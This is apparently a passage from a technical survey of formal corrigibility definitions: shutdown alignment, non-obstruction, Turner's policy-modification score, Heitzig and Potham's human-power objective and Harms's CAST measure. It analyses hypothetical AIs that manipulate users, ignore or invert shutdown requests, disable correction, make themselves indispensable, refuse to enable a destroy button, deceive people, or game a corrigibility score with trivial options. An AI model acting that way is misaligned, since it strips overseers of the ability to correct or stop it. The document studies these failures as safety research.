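The formal version of condition (c) is much stronger than this explanation suggests. If the human might ask for shutdown at all, it must remain possible that shutdown is better, whatever the AI observes. The honest chatbot fails this condition because when its user lets it continue, it knows that she is better off continuing. A more serious problem is that the condition tests whether shutdown is better with the same strict inequality as the definition of shutdown alignment, and that inequality never holds for a shutdown aligned policy. If (c) is read literally, such a policy can satisfy it only if nobody ever asks it to shut down, which makes its obedience trivial.

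The informal argument still holds if the condition compares carrying on with stopping, and applies separately to each thing the AI might observe. The honest chatbot then passes and the manipulate-invert chatbot fails, as they should.

Even then, alignment gives only the weak kind of instructability. The AI has to obey requests that people actually make, but it can ignore a request that a vigilant person would never have made.

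### Non-obstruction in a shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt's version of Turner's test starts from a comparison with shutdown. A policy weakly outperforms shutdown if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

The comparison has to be "at least" rather than "more than". The two sides are equal for an AI that always shuts down, so "more than" would make it count as obstructive, even though it obeys every shutdown request and never leaves anyone worse off than shutdown would.

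The next step is to change what the human wants while keeping the AI's policy the same. A function $g^U$ replaces the rule that determines her utility. Since someone with different values will usually behave differently, a function $g^H$ also replaces the rule that determines her request. For example, a user who comes to like the chatbot may stop asking it to shut down. Given a list of pairs $(g^U, g^H)$, a policy is non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutdown after every change on the list.

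Turner's test compares the AI with a baseline in which nobody ever activated it. Carey and Everitt's version instead uses a forced shutdown that comes after the AI's earlier decisions at $D_1$, so everything those decisions did to the human stays in place.

Some changes would make the test unfair. Suppose a user who enjoyed the chatbot comes to dislike it, but is too distracted to press the button. An honest, obedient chatbot keeps running and she gets −1, compared with 0 under shutdown. It would have stopped if she had asked. Carey and Everitt set such cases aside by considering only vigilance-preserving changes. The condition is

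$$C(\epsilon) = 0 \implies C_{g^H, g^U}(\epsilon) = 0,$$

where $C = 0$ means that the human is vigilant and $\epsilon$ stands for all the chance factors in the model. However those factors turn out, if she was vigilant before the change, she must still be vigilant after it. If she wasn't vigilant before, the condition requires nothing of her.

### Why only obedience and vigilance pass

Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that a policy is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change if and only if it obeys the human and keeps them vigilant.

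For one direction, take a policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance, and change what the human wants in a way that preserves vigilance. The AI is still obedient, because obedience concerns what happens when somebody forces the shutdown request. Forcing the request overrides any new rule for making it, and the human's utility comes after shutdown in the causal chain, so changing that utility can't affect whether the AI shuts down. The proof of Proposition 6 needs caution only in its last step, so the earlier steps still show that the human does at least as well as under shutdown.

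To prove the converse, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks vigilance or obedience and construct a hypothetical person for whom it would be disastrous.

Suppose vigilance fails. Let $A$ be the set of situations in which the human should ask for shutdown, given the AI's policy. Leave her behaviour alone and give her the utility function

$$g^U = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if } pa^H \in A \text{ and } S \neq 0, \\ U & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

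where $\alpha$ is a large number. She now suffers badly whenever the AI keeps running in a situation where she should have stopped it. Such cases have positive probability, so raising $\alpha$ pushes her expected utility as low as one likes. It doesn't affect her utility under forced shutdown, because the penalty never applies there.

Suppose an obedient chatbot talks every user into staying. Three in four users gain 1 by staying and the fourth loses 1, so the average is $\frac34 - \frac14 = \frac12$, which is better than the 0 from shutdown. If the fourth user instead loses 7, the average is $\frac34 - \frac74 = -1$, and the chatbot is obstructive.

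Suppose instead that vigilance holds but the AI is disobedient. Then there is some situation, call it $pa^*$, in which it might not shut down if someone forced the request. The construction changes both the human's behaviour and her utility:

$$g^H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } pa^H = pa^*, \\ \text{as before} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad g^U = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if } H = 0 \text{ and } S \neq 0, \\ U & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

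She now asks for shutdown in the situation where the AI might ignore her, and she hates being ignored. Vigilance still holds, because she only asks for shutdown more often and otherwise behaves the same. This test catches the chatbot that a company offers only to people who enjoy it, and that would ignore a request to stop if it got one. Its users currently average +1. If they all start asking it to stop, and each values being ignored at −10, they average −10, compared with 0 under shutdown.

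The theorem explains why the definitions of obedience and vigilance require probability one. Any lapse, however rare, makes the AI obstructive for somebody, though possibly only for somebody with extreme values. If a chatbot talks one user in a thousand into staying when she shouldn't, and is worth +1 to everyone else, it becomes obstructive only if that one user loses more than 999. The proof shows that such a person could exist, but not that she is likely to.

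This limits how far the theorem supports Dennis's conjecture, and Carey and Everitt claim only that it partly confirms the conjecture. Obedience and vigilance are necessary if the AI must pass for every vigilance-preserving change, but Turner's test uses a chosen set of goals, and a disobedient AI can pass if that set is small enough. For example, the chatbot that ignores requests obstructs nobody as long as everyone keeps enjoying it.

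The restriction to vigilance-preserving changes also permits behavior that Turner wanted to rule out. Suppose a chatbot talks all its users out of ever leaving, but its present users are all better off staying. It is obedient because it would stop if anyone asked, and vigilance holds because none of these users ought to stop it, so by Theorem 14 it is non-obstructive. Yet if one of them had been better off leaving, the chatbot would have talked her out of that too, and she would have got −1 when she could have had 0. Turner's test counts this against the chatbot because it is based on how she would really have acted, whereas Carey and Everitt's test excludes the case because she would no longer be vigilant.

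### Where shutdown alignment fails the test

Shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction, even for vigilance-preserving changes (Proposition 15). Carey and Everitt show this with the manipulate-invert chatbot by changing its user's values so that she simply wants it to obey her. They report an expected utility of −1 for the chatbot and 0 for shutdown.

One way to get these figures is to give her +1 when the outcome matches her request and −1 when it doesn't. The chatbot always does the opposite of what she asks, so she always gets −1. Forced shutdown matches her request only in the half of cases where she asks for shutdown, so she averages 0.

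Her behaviour hasn't changed, and she is still vigilant. When she asks for shutdown, there is nothing more for her to do. When she asks the chatbot to carry on, it shuts down anyway, so she does no worse than under forced shutdown. The result also holds under a milder scoring in which she loses 1 if the chatbot runs against her wishes, gains 1 if it runs when she wants it to, and gets 0 whenever it stops. The chatbot's average score is then $-\frac12$, still below 0.

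The chatbot's method worked because reversing her request recovered her original values. It can't detect that she now cares about something else, and telling it doesn't help. An obedient AI doesn't need to detect this, because she can stop it for any reason, including one its builders didn't anticipate.

Carey and Everitt add that instructable policies are non-obstructive over a strictly larger set of changes than shutdown aligned ones. This compares guarantees that cover every policy of each type. Instructable policies are all shutdown aligned, so any guarantee for shutdown aligned policies covers them too. The comparison doesn't hold for every pair of individual policies. Suppose only one user in four is better off with the chat, and then everyone becomes too distracted to ask for shutdown. The honest, obedient chatbot keeps running for all of them and averages $\frac14 - \frac34 = -\frac12$.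 The manipulate-invert chatbot takes their silence as a request to carry on and does the opposite, so it shuts down and gets 0, which is better for the users only by luck.

### What goes missing without caution

Theorem 14 doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive AI may still make itself indispensable. The chatbot that holds the only copy of a user's notes is an example. Because the chatbot is obedient and the user is vigilant, it outperforms shutdown (−1 against −3), and it still does after any change in what she wants that preserves her vigilance.

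| Chatbot | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive (all vigilance-preserving changes) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, obeys | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Honest, ignores requests | no | no | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | no | no | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | yes | no | 1/2 |
| Holds her only notes, obeys | yes | yes | −1 |

Turner's original test does better here. If she would have been at 0 had she never switched the chatbot on, the chatbot has left her 1 worse off, so by that test it obstructs her. The formal version leaves out this loss because it happened at $D_1$, before the comparison begins. Requiring caution makes the loss count again, provided that somebody sets the neutral level at how well off she would be without the chatbot.

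But a baseline in which the AI never runs also has problems. If a hostile AI was going to arrive soon and kill everyone, then an AI that kills everyone first is "not obstructive". Turner suggests interpreting the baseline sensibly, by imagining people pursuing their goals with their own powers for a limited time, such as a month or a year.

### Objections to Turner's test

The result depends heavily on the function $\text{pol}$, which describes how people would act on each goal. Under the convenient assumption that they act well, an AI could pass even if it created conditions in which skilful people flourish and everyone else fails badly. The guarantee would apply only to people as competent as the definition assumed, and much of the worry about AI is that people will make catastrophic mistakes.

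Assuming that people act as they really would leads to a different problem. An AI must then match whatever they would have achieved without it on every single goal, including outcomes they would have stumbled into by mistake. This can rule out good advice. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want $P$ or $Q$, and their current plan happens to be ideal for $Q$. An AI knows of a plan that is nearly as good for $Q$ and much better for $P$ (the 90 is invented):

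| Goal they turn out to have | Current plan | Plan the AI could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 100 | 99 |
| $P$ | 40 | 90 |

If the two goals are equally likely, the advice raises people's expected score from 70 to 94.5. But a strictly non-obstructive AI can't give the advice if doing so would leave people worse off on $Q$ than they would be without the AI. The rule might also give the AI a reason to help people commit to the current plan before they have time to reconsider, since reconsidering could lower the score on $Q$ too.

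Turner accepts that this is a problem and suggests a small margin. If people only have to keep, say, 98% of what they could have achieved without the AI, then the advice passes, and so does taking a few years to think before doing anything irreversible. The critic who raised the objection agrees that a margin resolves the likely cases but knows of no general way to set its size. Margins can also compound. If an AI may reduce what people can achieve by 2% at each of 35 successive decisions, and each reduction is measured from what the previous one left, people could end up with about half of what they could have achieved at the start.

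Another suggestion is to compare the AI with people who have no AI but know everything it knows. Withholding information to keep the baseline low then no longer helps an AI pass. The critic proposed this repair but later gave up on it because it brings back the first problem, that the AI may plan for people who are better informed than the ones it has to deal with.

Turner replies more broadly that he meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow or a criterion for selecting one. For that purpose, it is enough that real people are reasonably good at pursuing the goals in question. This seems a fair defence of the concept, but the objections still hold for a developer who wants a condition to test a system against.

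Carey and Everitt's version allows the advice. The AI gives it at $D_1$, so people have it whether or not the AI then shuts down, and a user with goal $Q$ gets 99 on both sides of the comparison. For the same reason, the definition also permits what the chatbot did when it took its user's notes.

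## Measuring how much human choices change what happens

Carey and Everitt's obedience condition is all or nothing and concerns only shutdown, so it doesn't distinguish an AI that people can only switch off from one they can redirect to any task. Several researchers have instead tried to measure how much control people have, by varying what people do and looking at how much the AI, or the world around it, changes in response. Such a measure doesn't require a utility function for the human, so it avoids the circularity objection to vigilance and caution.

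### Counting the policies a person can install

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, measures how far a person can change an AI's policy. A human and an AI act in a shared environment. At each step:

1. Each picks an action according to their current policy.
2. The environment moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and both actions.
3. A modification function $f$ updates both policies. For the AI, $\pi^{AI}_{t+1} = f(\pi^{AI}_t, s_t, a^H, a^{AI})$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^{AI}$ are the two actions.

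The modification function is part of the environment, and neither player controls it. For example, typing new instructions into a terminal may replace the AI's policy, unless the AI has disabled the terminal.

Turner scores the AI's policy at time $t$ by the influence the human has over its policy at a later time $n$:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{H})} I\left(\pi^H_t;\ \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

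Here $\Pi^H$ is the set of policies that the human could think of and carry out, and $p$ is a probability distribution over them. $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable tells about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

The score compares policies rather than actions. If an AI jumps left whenever a person jumps left, this adds nothing to its score, because its policy of copying her has not changed.

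Turner's example has three places, A, B and C. The AI starts at B and has ten steps. If its first move is to disable correction, it can move freely among the three places. Otherwise, a correction takes effect and its new policy takes it to A.

Disabling correction brings the score to 0. If the AI leaves correction open and the person can send it to any of the three places, the score is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If she can only choose between A and B, it is 1 bit. If the correction to A comes whatever she does, the score is 0, even though the AI accepts it, because she has no choice to make. If she could also leave the AI's old policy in place, the score would return to 1 bit.

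### Influence without direction

Suppose a person wants an AI to adopt one of two policies, left or right, and is equally likely to choose either.

| What the AI does | Possible results, each with probability 1/2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts her choice | (left, left), (right, right) | 1 bit |
| Always adopts left | (left, left), (right, left) | 0 bits |
| Adopts the opposite | (left, right), (right, left) | 1 bit |

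In the first and last rows, each result contributes $\frac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \frac12$. In the middle row, the AI's policy is left in any case, so each result contributes $\frac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2} = 0$.

The AI that does the opposite gets the maximum score because its policy depends completely on her choice. A person who knows about the reversal can ask for the opposite of what she wants, but one who doesn't will get the wrong policy every time. Turner acknowledges this problem. The score also doesn't always fall as the AI becomes less reliable. An AI that adopts her choice 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. The score drops to 0 at 50% and then rises again, so an AI that adopts her choice only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits.

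### The best case over human behaviour

The maximum in Turner's formula makes the score depend on what people could do rather than what they are likely to do. Suppose an AI adopts whichever of two settings its user picks, but talks 99 users in 100 into picking the first. It still scores 1 bit, because the maximum is taken over every possible mix of human behaviour, including one where half of all users pick the second setting. If the formula used people's actual behaviour instead, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. But that lower figure wouldn't show that the AI had influenced anyone, since it would be the same if 99 users in 100 simply preferred the first setting.

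Turner does want the score to reflect manipulation. In another example, a person and an AI are deciding whether to paint a room red or blue, and she can type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. One of the AI's moves has some chance of fixing the colour and cancelling whatever she typed. If she was choosing between two new policies and this chance is 40%, the score for that attempt falls from 1 bit to 0.6 bits. But persuasion doesn't change the score, because she presumably has some policy of ignoring it.

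So steering people lowers the score only if it weakens the policies they would have used to resist it. Turner builds this into the rules of the painting example. In practice, someone would first have to define manipulation, and that definition would have the loopholes that Soares and colleagues warned about.

tailcalled, commenting on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* under that online name, gives several cases where a high score goes with very little control. Imagine locking a person in a box with a computer that can reprogram the AI completely but requires a password she doesn't know. One of her possible policies is to type the right password, so the score is very high. Turner's restriction to policies she could think of should exclude this, but it is hard to state a rule that does.

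The problem gets worse if an AI tries to raise its own score. A significant correction might stop it from pursuing the score, so it has a reason to offer trivial ones first, such as changes to how it would behave in situations that never arise. Twenty independent yes-or-no settings of this kind would add 20 bits to the score, while a working off switch might add one more. An AI could also offer to do anything a person asks once she enters its torture chamber. tailcalled points out that this counts as highly corrigible, because the maximum can come from policies that nobody would follow. Turner himself mentions an AI that kills a person just before adopting the policy she asked for, which also scores well.

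Another reader objects that bad policies probably outnumber good ones. If there are $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones, a person has about 100 bits of influence when choosing only among the good ones and about 166 when choosing only among the bad ones. The reader suggests weighting changes by how much people care about them, and thinks non-obstruction already captures that far better.

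Turner replies that he was proposing a way to measure one part of corrigibility, not something to build into an AI, and that letting a smart AI optimise this measure would be unsafe. That answers the objections about incentives, but the password and the bad policies remain problems even for someone who only wants to measure.

tailcalled's *Stop button* proposes an alternative that does specify a direction. The AI's utility function refers to two hypothetical cases. In one, a human tries to press the stop button, and the AI gains utility if the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down. In the other, nobody tries to press it, and the AI gains utility by achieving its original goal. Because the utility function stipulates whether somebody tries, the AI gains nothing by changing the human's mind. This resembles the intervention do($H = 0$) in the test for obedience, and an AI that did the opposite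 would fail it.

The approach works for a stop button because there is only one right response to a request to stop. A later proposal, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, extends the idea to richer kinds of control by rewarding an AI when what people want affects what happens. This means training the AI on many hypothetical human behaviours. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow more than a million combinations, most of them unlike anything real people would do, so the realistic ones might hardly affect the training.

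### Why few reward functions favour correction

Turner also asked which reward functions would lead an AI in the three-place example to leave correction open. The AI gets its reward at the last step for where it ends up, and it knows that correction would force it to go to A. The AI is weakly corrigible to that correction if at least one of its optimal policies doesn't disable the correction, and strictly corrigible if none of them do.

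Suppose the reward can depend on whether the AI accepted correction as well as on where it ends up. There are then four possible endings: corrected at A, or uncorrected at A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these endings, and "corrected at A" gets the highest reward in six of them, so the AI is strictly corrigible in only a quarter of cases. With 100 places instead of three, the share falls to 1 in 101. The AI can reach more endings by disabling correction than by accepting it, so one of those endings probably has the highest reward.

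If the reward depends only on the place, strict corrigibility is impossible, because an AI that has disabled correction can still walk to A and collect the same reward. The AI is weakly corrigible if no place has a higher reward than A. When the three rewards differ, this is true in a third of the arrangements.

An overseer usually wants to be able to choose the correction later. For the AI to be weakly corrigible to A, B and C, each place must give at least as much reward as the others. All three must therefore give the same reward, so the AI has no reason to do anything in particular. A reward that depends on correction can avoid this problem by being higher for every corrected ending than for any uncorrected one. But this gives the AI a reason to manipulate the overseer into correcting it if she wasn't planning to.

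These results depend on several assumptions:

- The AI follows an optimal policy and has time to reach every place.
- The reward depends only on the final state, or on the final state and action. A reward for the whole course of events could penalise the act of disabling correction, though Turner regards this as a patch.
- The AI's behaviour doesn't affect which correction it gets. If it did, the AI might have less reason to avoid correction but more reason to steer people towards one that suited its original goal.

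The fractions also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers don't pick rewards at random. The analysis treats reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which Turner has since called a mistake. The result describes optimal policies and doesn't predict how often trained systems will resist correction.

### Measuring whether people can reach their goals

Another of tailcalled's objections is that an AI's policy is far removed from its effects. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure the effects instead. They list many goals a person might have, each of them a set of states she might want the world to be in. For each goal $g$, they estimate the probability $V(g)$ that she would reach it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

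$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

The AI never has to guess which goal she has. If she can reach any one of $k$ goals for certain, her power is $\log_2 k$. The exponent $\zeta$ makes reliable outcomes count for more. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses lets her reach any one of four goals with probability one half, which gives her $\log_2(4 \times \frac14) = 0$ bits. If four outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, her power is −2 bits.

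Estimating $V(g)$ requires a model of how the human behaves. Heitzig and Potham assume that she acts partly from habit and partly by choosing what seems best, with some mistakes. They also assume that she plans for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. They include this last assumption, which they don't claim is realistic, because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons, since she is more likely to get what she wants if she knows what each button does.

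With this model, the measure can distinguish following a person from doing the opposite. Suppose a user trusts the labels on two buttons and presses the wrong one 10% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, her power is:

| What the AI does | Mutual information between her goal and the outcome | Her power $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Always delivers the first option | 0 | 0 |
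| Secretly does the opposite | 0.53 | −5.64 |

The last AI gives her what she wants only when she slips, so $W = \log_2(2 \times 0.1^2) = -5.64$. If she found out about the reversal, she could press the other button and her power would return to 0.70. But these figures are accurate only if the model of the user is. If the AI wrongly assumed that she knew about the reversal, it would calculate her power as 0.70 bits while she kept getting the wrong thing.

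*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives nearly the same formula from axioms, using a probability discounted for delay. The axioms require, for example, that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, that making an already likely goal more likely at the expense of an unlikely one increases power, and that power adds up across independent situations. They determine the form of the measure but not the value of $\zeta$.

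The measure is related to "empowerment", an older quantity that also inspired Turner's score. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. If a person makes a one-step choice without mistakes, each outcome is a goal, and $\zeta = 1$, then her power $W$ is at least as large as her empowerment. This bound can fail for people who make mistakes, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

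This affects how many options an AI should offer. Suppose it can offer $k$ options, each leading to a different goal, and the user picks the one she wants with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Her power is greatest at

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19 options, which give her 2.4 bits. A hundred options would give her only 1.5 bits, because she would usually pick the wrong one. An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

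Mistakes also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In an example with a 10% error rate and a user who discounts each step of delay by 1%, the AI in the 2025 paper asks for confirmation twice before it acts. In the 2026 paper it asks once, because the revised calculation also counts the delay in the first round of questions.

### Adding up power across people

To get a single objective from many people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

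$$U = -\left(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$, and the AI tries to make the discounted sum of $U$ over time as large as it can, with some randomness in its choices. A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power, and $\eta > 1$ discourages large swings in power over time.

The paper sets $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last yes-or-no choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum in brackets is $\frac12 + \frac12 = 1$. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person contributes 1, and the total exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. The AI therefore never prefers to take one person's last bit in order to give the other more power.

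But with three people the protection fails. If each has 1 bit, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person down to 0 bits and raising the other two to 3 bits gives $1 + \frac18 + \frac18 = 1.25$, which the AI prefers. The 2026 paper shows that a $\xi$ of at least $\log_2(k + 1)$ is enough to protect one person's last bit against gains by $k$ others who start with one bit each. For a million others, that is about 20.

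The 2025 paper tests the objective in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human, who is stuck behind a locked door. Every open cell counts as a possible goal for the human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without learning which cell the human wanted to reach. This shows that the objective can produce useful help in a simple world. With only one human, the experiment couldn't test trade-offs between people, and it didn't test whether the robot would accept correction.

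### When a powerful human can't switch the AI off

Heitzig and Potham analyse shutdown separately, with a pause button and a destroy button that the AI can enable or disable. Pressing a working button counts as one more goal the human can reach. If she can already reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the AI's help, a working button raises this to 101, an increase of 0.014 bits. But destroying the AI would permanently end its help.

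Suppose she has a 1% chance at each step of pausing the AI and a 1% chance of destroying it, and the AI discounts the future by 1% per step. The AI never enables the destroy button if the AI's help adds anything to her power. It enables the pause button unless she could reach only about one goal without the AI. If the chance that she destroys the AI falls to 0.1% per step, it enables the destroy button only if she could reach at least about 92 of the 100 goals on her own.

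So an AI can maximise this measure of human power and still refuse to let people switch it off permanently, especially when they depend on it most. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, because the AI refuses only when refusing increases human power. But the AI relies on its own estimate of how much it helps. If that estimate is wrong, people need to be able to switch it off, and the same error gives the AI a reason to prevent them. As a possible remedy, both papers suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will fail or turn against people, which should at least discourage it from making them dependent on it.

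The objective can also favour deception. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If each correctly predicts what the other will do, one has a one-in-three chance of reaching her goal and the other is certain to reach his. If the AI convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the sum in brackets falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the AI scores better by misleading them.

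Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in large environments. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, which would make the AI's estimates wishful thinking.

### What a measure can establish without knowing people's values

A score of zero on Turner's measure means that nothing people could think of doing would affect the AI's later policy, so they can't correct it, whatever they want. A high score establishes much less, because the available changes may be trivial, harmful or the reverse of what people asked for.

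Measuring progress towards possible goals solves part of this problem, but somebody still has to write the list of goals. Suppose the list contains 1,000 goals about the colour of a room and ten about who governs the country, and a person can reach them all. Losing the ten political goals lowers the measure by only 0.014 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list can distort the measure when some kinds of goal come in many more variations than others. Weighting goals by how much they matter would help, but it again requires knowing people's values. Max Harms's value-weighted measure of the principal's power does something similar.

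Poor human judgment can also lead an AI that maximises human power to take options away. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. The AI lets her have it only if the chance that she takes it is less than about one in a million per step. Most people would probably approve of withholding the pill, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that the AI expects to reduce her power later, including a choice to destroy the AI.

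It also matters whose choices count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that earlier work on helping people without knowing their goals mostly considered one assistant and one user, or treated the user and bystanders as adversaries. Heitzig and Potham include many people, but one of their axioms counts everyone's power equally. If an intruder and the principal swapped levels of power, so that the intruder could redirect the AI and the principal could not, the total would stay the same.

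## Corrigibility defined as preserving the principal's power

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that counts only the principal's power, so an intruder's gain can't make up for the principal's loss. The measure is part of a larger proposal called CAST ("corrigibility as singular target"). In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) argues that developers should build AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, by which he means empowering its principal to find and fix the AI's flaws and mistakes. He discarded the measure in November 2025 because he found that an AI could maximise it by ruining the world, but he still defends making corrigibility the only goal.

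### Why only one goal

Harms thinks earlier attempts at corrigibility failed largely because the AI also had a task to pursue, which gave it a reason to influence whether people stopped it. Suppose an AI scores a point for every paperclip it makes, or 100 points for shutting down if someone presses its stop button. It does best by blocking the button if paperclips are easy to make, and by pressing the button itself if they are hard to make.

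An AI whose only goal is corrigibility has no reason of its own to resist shutdown. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) expect it to protect itself only to keep a working tool available to its principal, so an order to shut down would override that motive.

*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), an essay that restates the proposal for a wider audience, warns that AI companies are on course to give highly capable AIs goals that conflict with corrigibility. Even a well-meant rule could create such a conflict. For example, an AI with a lasting goal of never depicting violence might resist a change that would let it document how a company mistreats animals, even if its developers now thought the rule was a mistake.

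Potham and Harms treat an order as a kind of correction, so an AI that cares only about being correctable would still do work. If the principal asks for pictures of cats, she is correcting the AI's mistake of not drawing cats, and an AI that ignored her would take away part of her power to correct it. So it checks for harmful side effects and starts drawing. If she tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, it shouldn't give the unexpired tins to a food bank instead, even if that would be a better use of them, because she didn't ask for that.

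### Power over one choice

Harms's measure starts with a person's power over one part of the world, such as what she eats. The formula uses these quantities:

- $x$ is the situation, including the AI and its policy.
- $v$ is the person's values, which give each outcome a score within a fixed range.
- $v'$ is a set of values she might have had instead, picked at random from a fixed distribution $Q$.
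- $a$ is what she does, and $d$ is the outcome.

Her local power is

$$
\text{localPower}(x,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\; a \sim P(A \mid x, v) \\ d \sim P(D \mid x, v', a)}}[v(d)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\; a' \sim P(A \mid x, v') \\ d' \sim P(D \mid x, v', a')}}[v(d')].
$$

In the main term, before the minus sign, she acts as someone with values $v$ would, but the world responds as if she held $v'$. In the subtracted term, she acts and the world responds as if she held $v'$. Both terms use $v$ to evaluate the outcome.

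The main term of the final formula pairs a person's values $v$ with a world in which her face, her diary and her history all misleadingly point to $v'$. If the outcome still suits $v$, her action must have brought it about. Harms first tried comparing what happens when she acts with what happens when she does nothing. However, an AI could read her body language, work out what she wants, and provide it as soon as she does anything at all. The comparison would then credit her with a lot of power, although it makes no difference which action she takes.

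### Queen Alice's servants

In Harms's example, Queen Alice has servants who bring her food. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each other dish 5%. Under $Q$, each dish's value is equally likely to be any whole number on the scale.

Careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She then gets pizza with probability

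$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.645,$$

and cake or broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. By her own values this is worth 44.5 on average. In the subtracted term, each dish is equally likely to arrive, because a person with random values is equally likely to favour any of them. That is worth $(80 + 10 - 50)/3 \approx 13.3$, so her local power is about 31.

The table adds three other sets of servants. The exact servants and the mind readers come from Harms, and the contrary servants are a further case.

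| Servants | Main term | Subtracted term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Exact: bring whatever she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Mind readers: bring her favourite, ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Contrary: bring one of the dishes she didn't order | −15 | 13.3 | −28.3 |

(Harms rounds the second result to 56.)

The mind readers would bring Alice pizza every day, which she values at 80, and she might be delighted with them. Harms still wants them to score zero because, if they misread her, nothing she said would make them bring anything else. He raises the same objection to any AI that treats orders only as evidence of what people want. Shutdown alignment permits such an AI.

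The contrary servants score below zero, whereas Turner's measure gives full marks to an AI that reliably does the opposite of what people ask.

A reader asked Harms why an AI wouldn't talk Alice into ordering whatever was easiest to provide. If an AI makes her order pizza regardless of her values, her order is the same in both terms of the measure and her power is zero. An AI that maximises the measure therefore has an incentive to keep her orders as dependent on her values as possible. It also has an incentive to help her say clearly what she wants, because servants who followed orders exactly would give her 66.7 points of power instead of 56.7 if she always ordered her favourite.

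### From local power to corrigibility

To get power in general, Harms averages local power over all the values a person might have:

$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}[\text{localPower}(x, v)].$$

Under the rules of the Alice example, exact servants give an average person about 43 points of power, and careless ones give about 23. The calculation uses $Q$ instead of Alice's actual values. Harms suggests giving more weight to simpler value functions, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, so the weights don't depend on what matters to real people.

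But $Q$ has to be fixed in advance. If it were the actual distribution of people's values, an AI could raise its score by changing that distribution. For example, if everyone were certain to have Alice's values, the subtracted term for exact servants would be 70, the same as the main term, and her power would be zero. Making people's values more random would lower the subtracted term and so increase her power. Harms notes that designing an AI that does this would be a really bad idea.

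Empowerment compares the AI's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$ of doing nothing:

$$\text{empowerment}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{power}(x) \mid \pi] - \mathbb{E}[\text{power}(x) \mid \pi_0].$$

If Alice would otherwise have careless servants and the AI makes them exact, its empowerment is about 19. Finally,

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}(\pi),$$

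where $\text{sim}(\pi)$ runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the AI's policy moves people's values away from what they would have been under the baseline. Harms multiplies the two factors because he doesn't know how much empowerment would make up for a given change in someone's values.

He warned from the start that the formula was wrong in several ways. It doesn't make the AI warn its principal about problems she hasn't foreseen, and it doesn't specify what the AI should do if she dies. It also doesn't ensure that the AI will behave safely if its picture of the world is mistaken, which is when people most need to correct it.

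### One shutdown command

Harms tests the formula on a shutdown problem with a single command. The test uses two equally weighted value functions. One assigns 1 if the AI ends up off and 0 if it ends up running, and the other assigns the reverse. People always ask for what they want.

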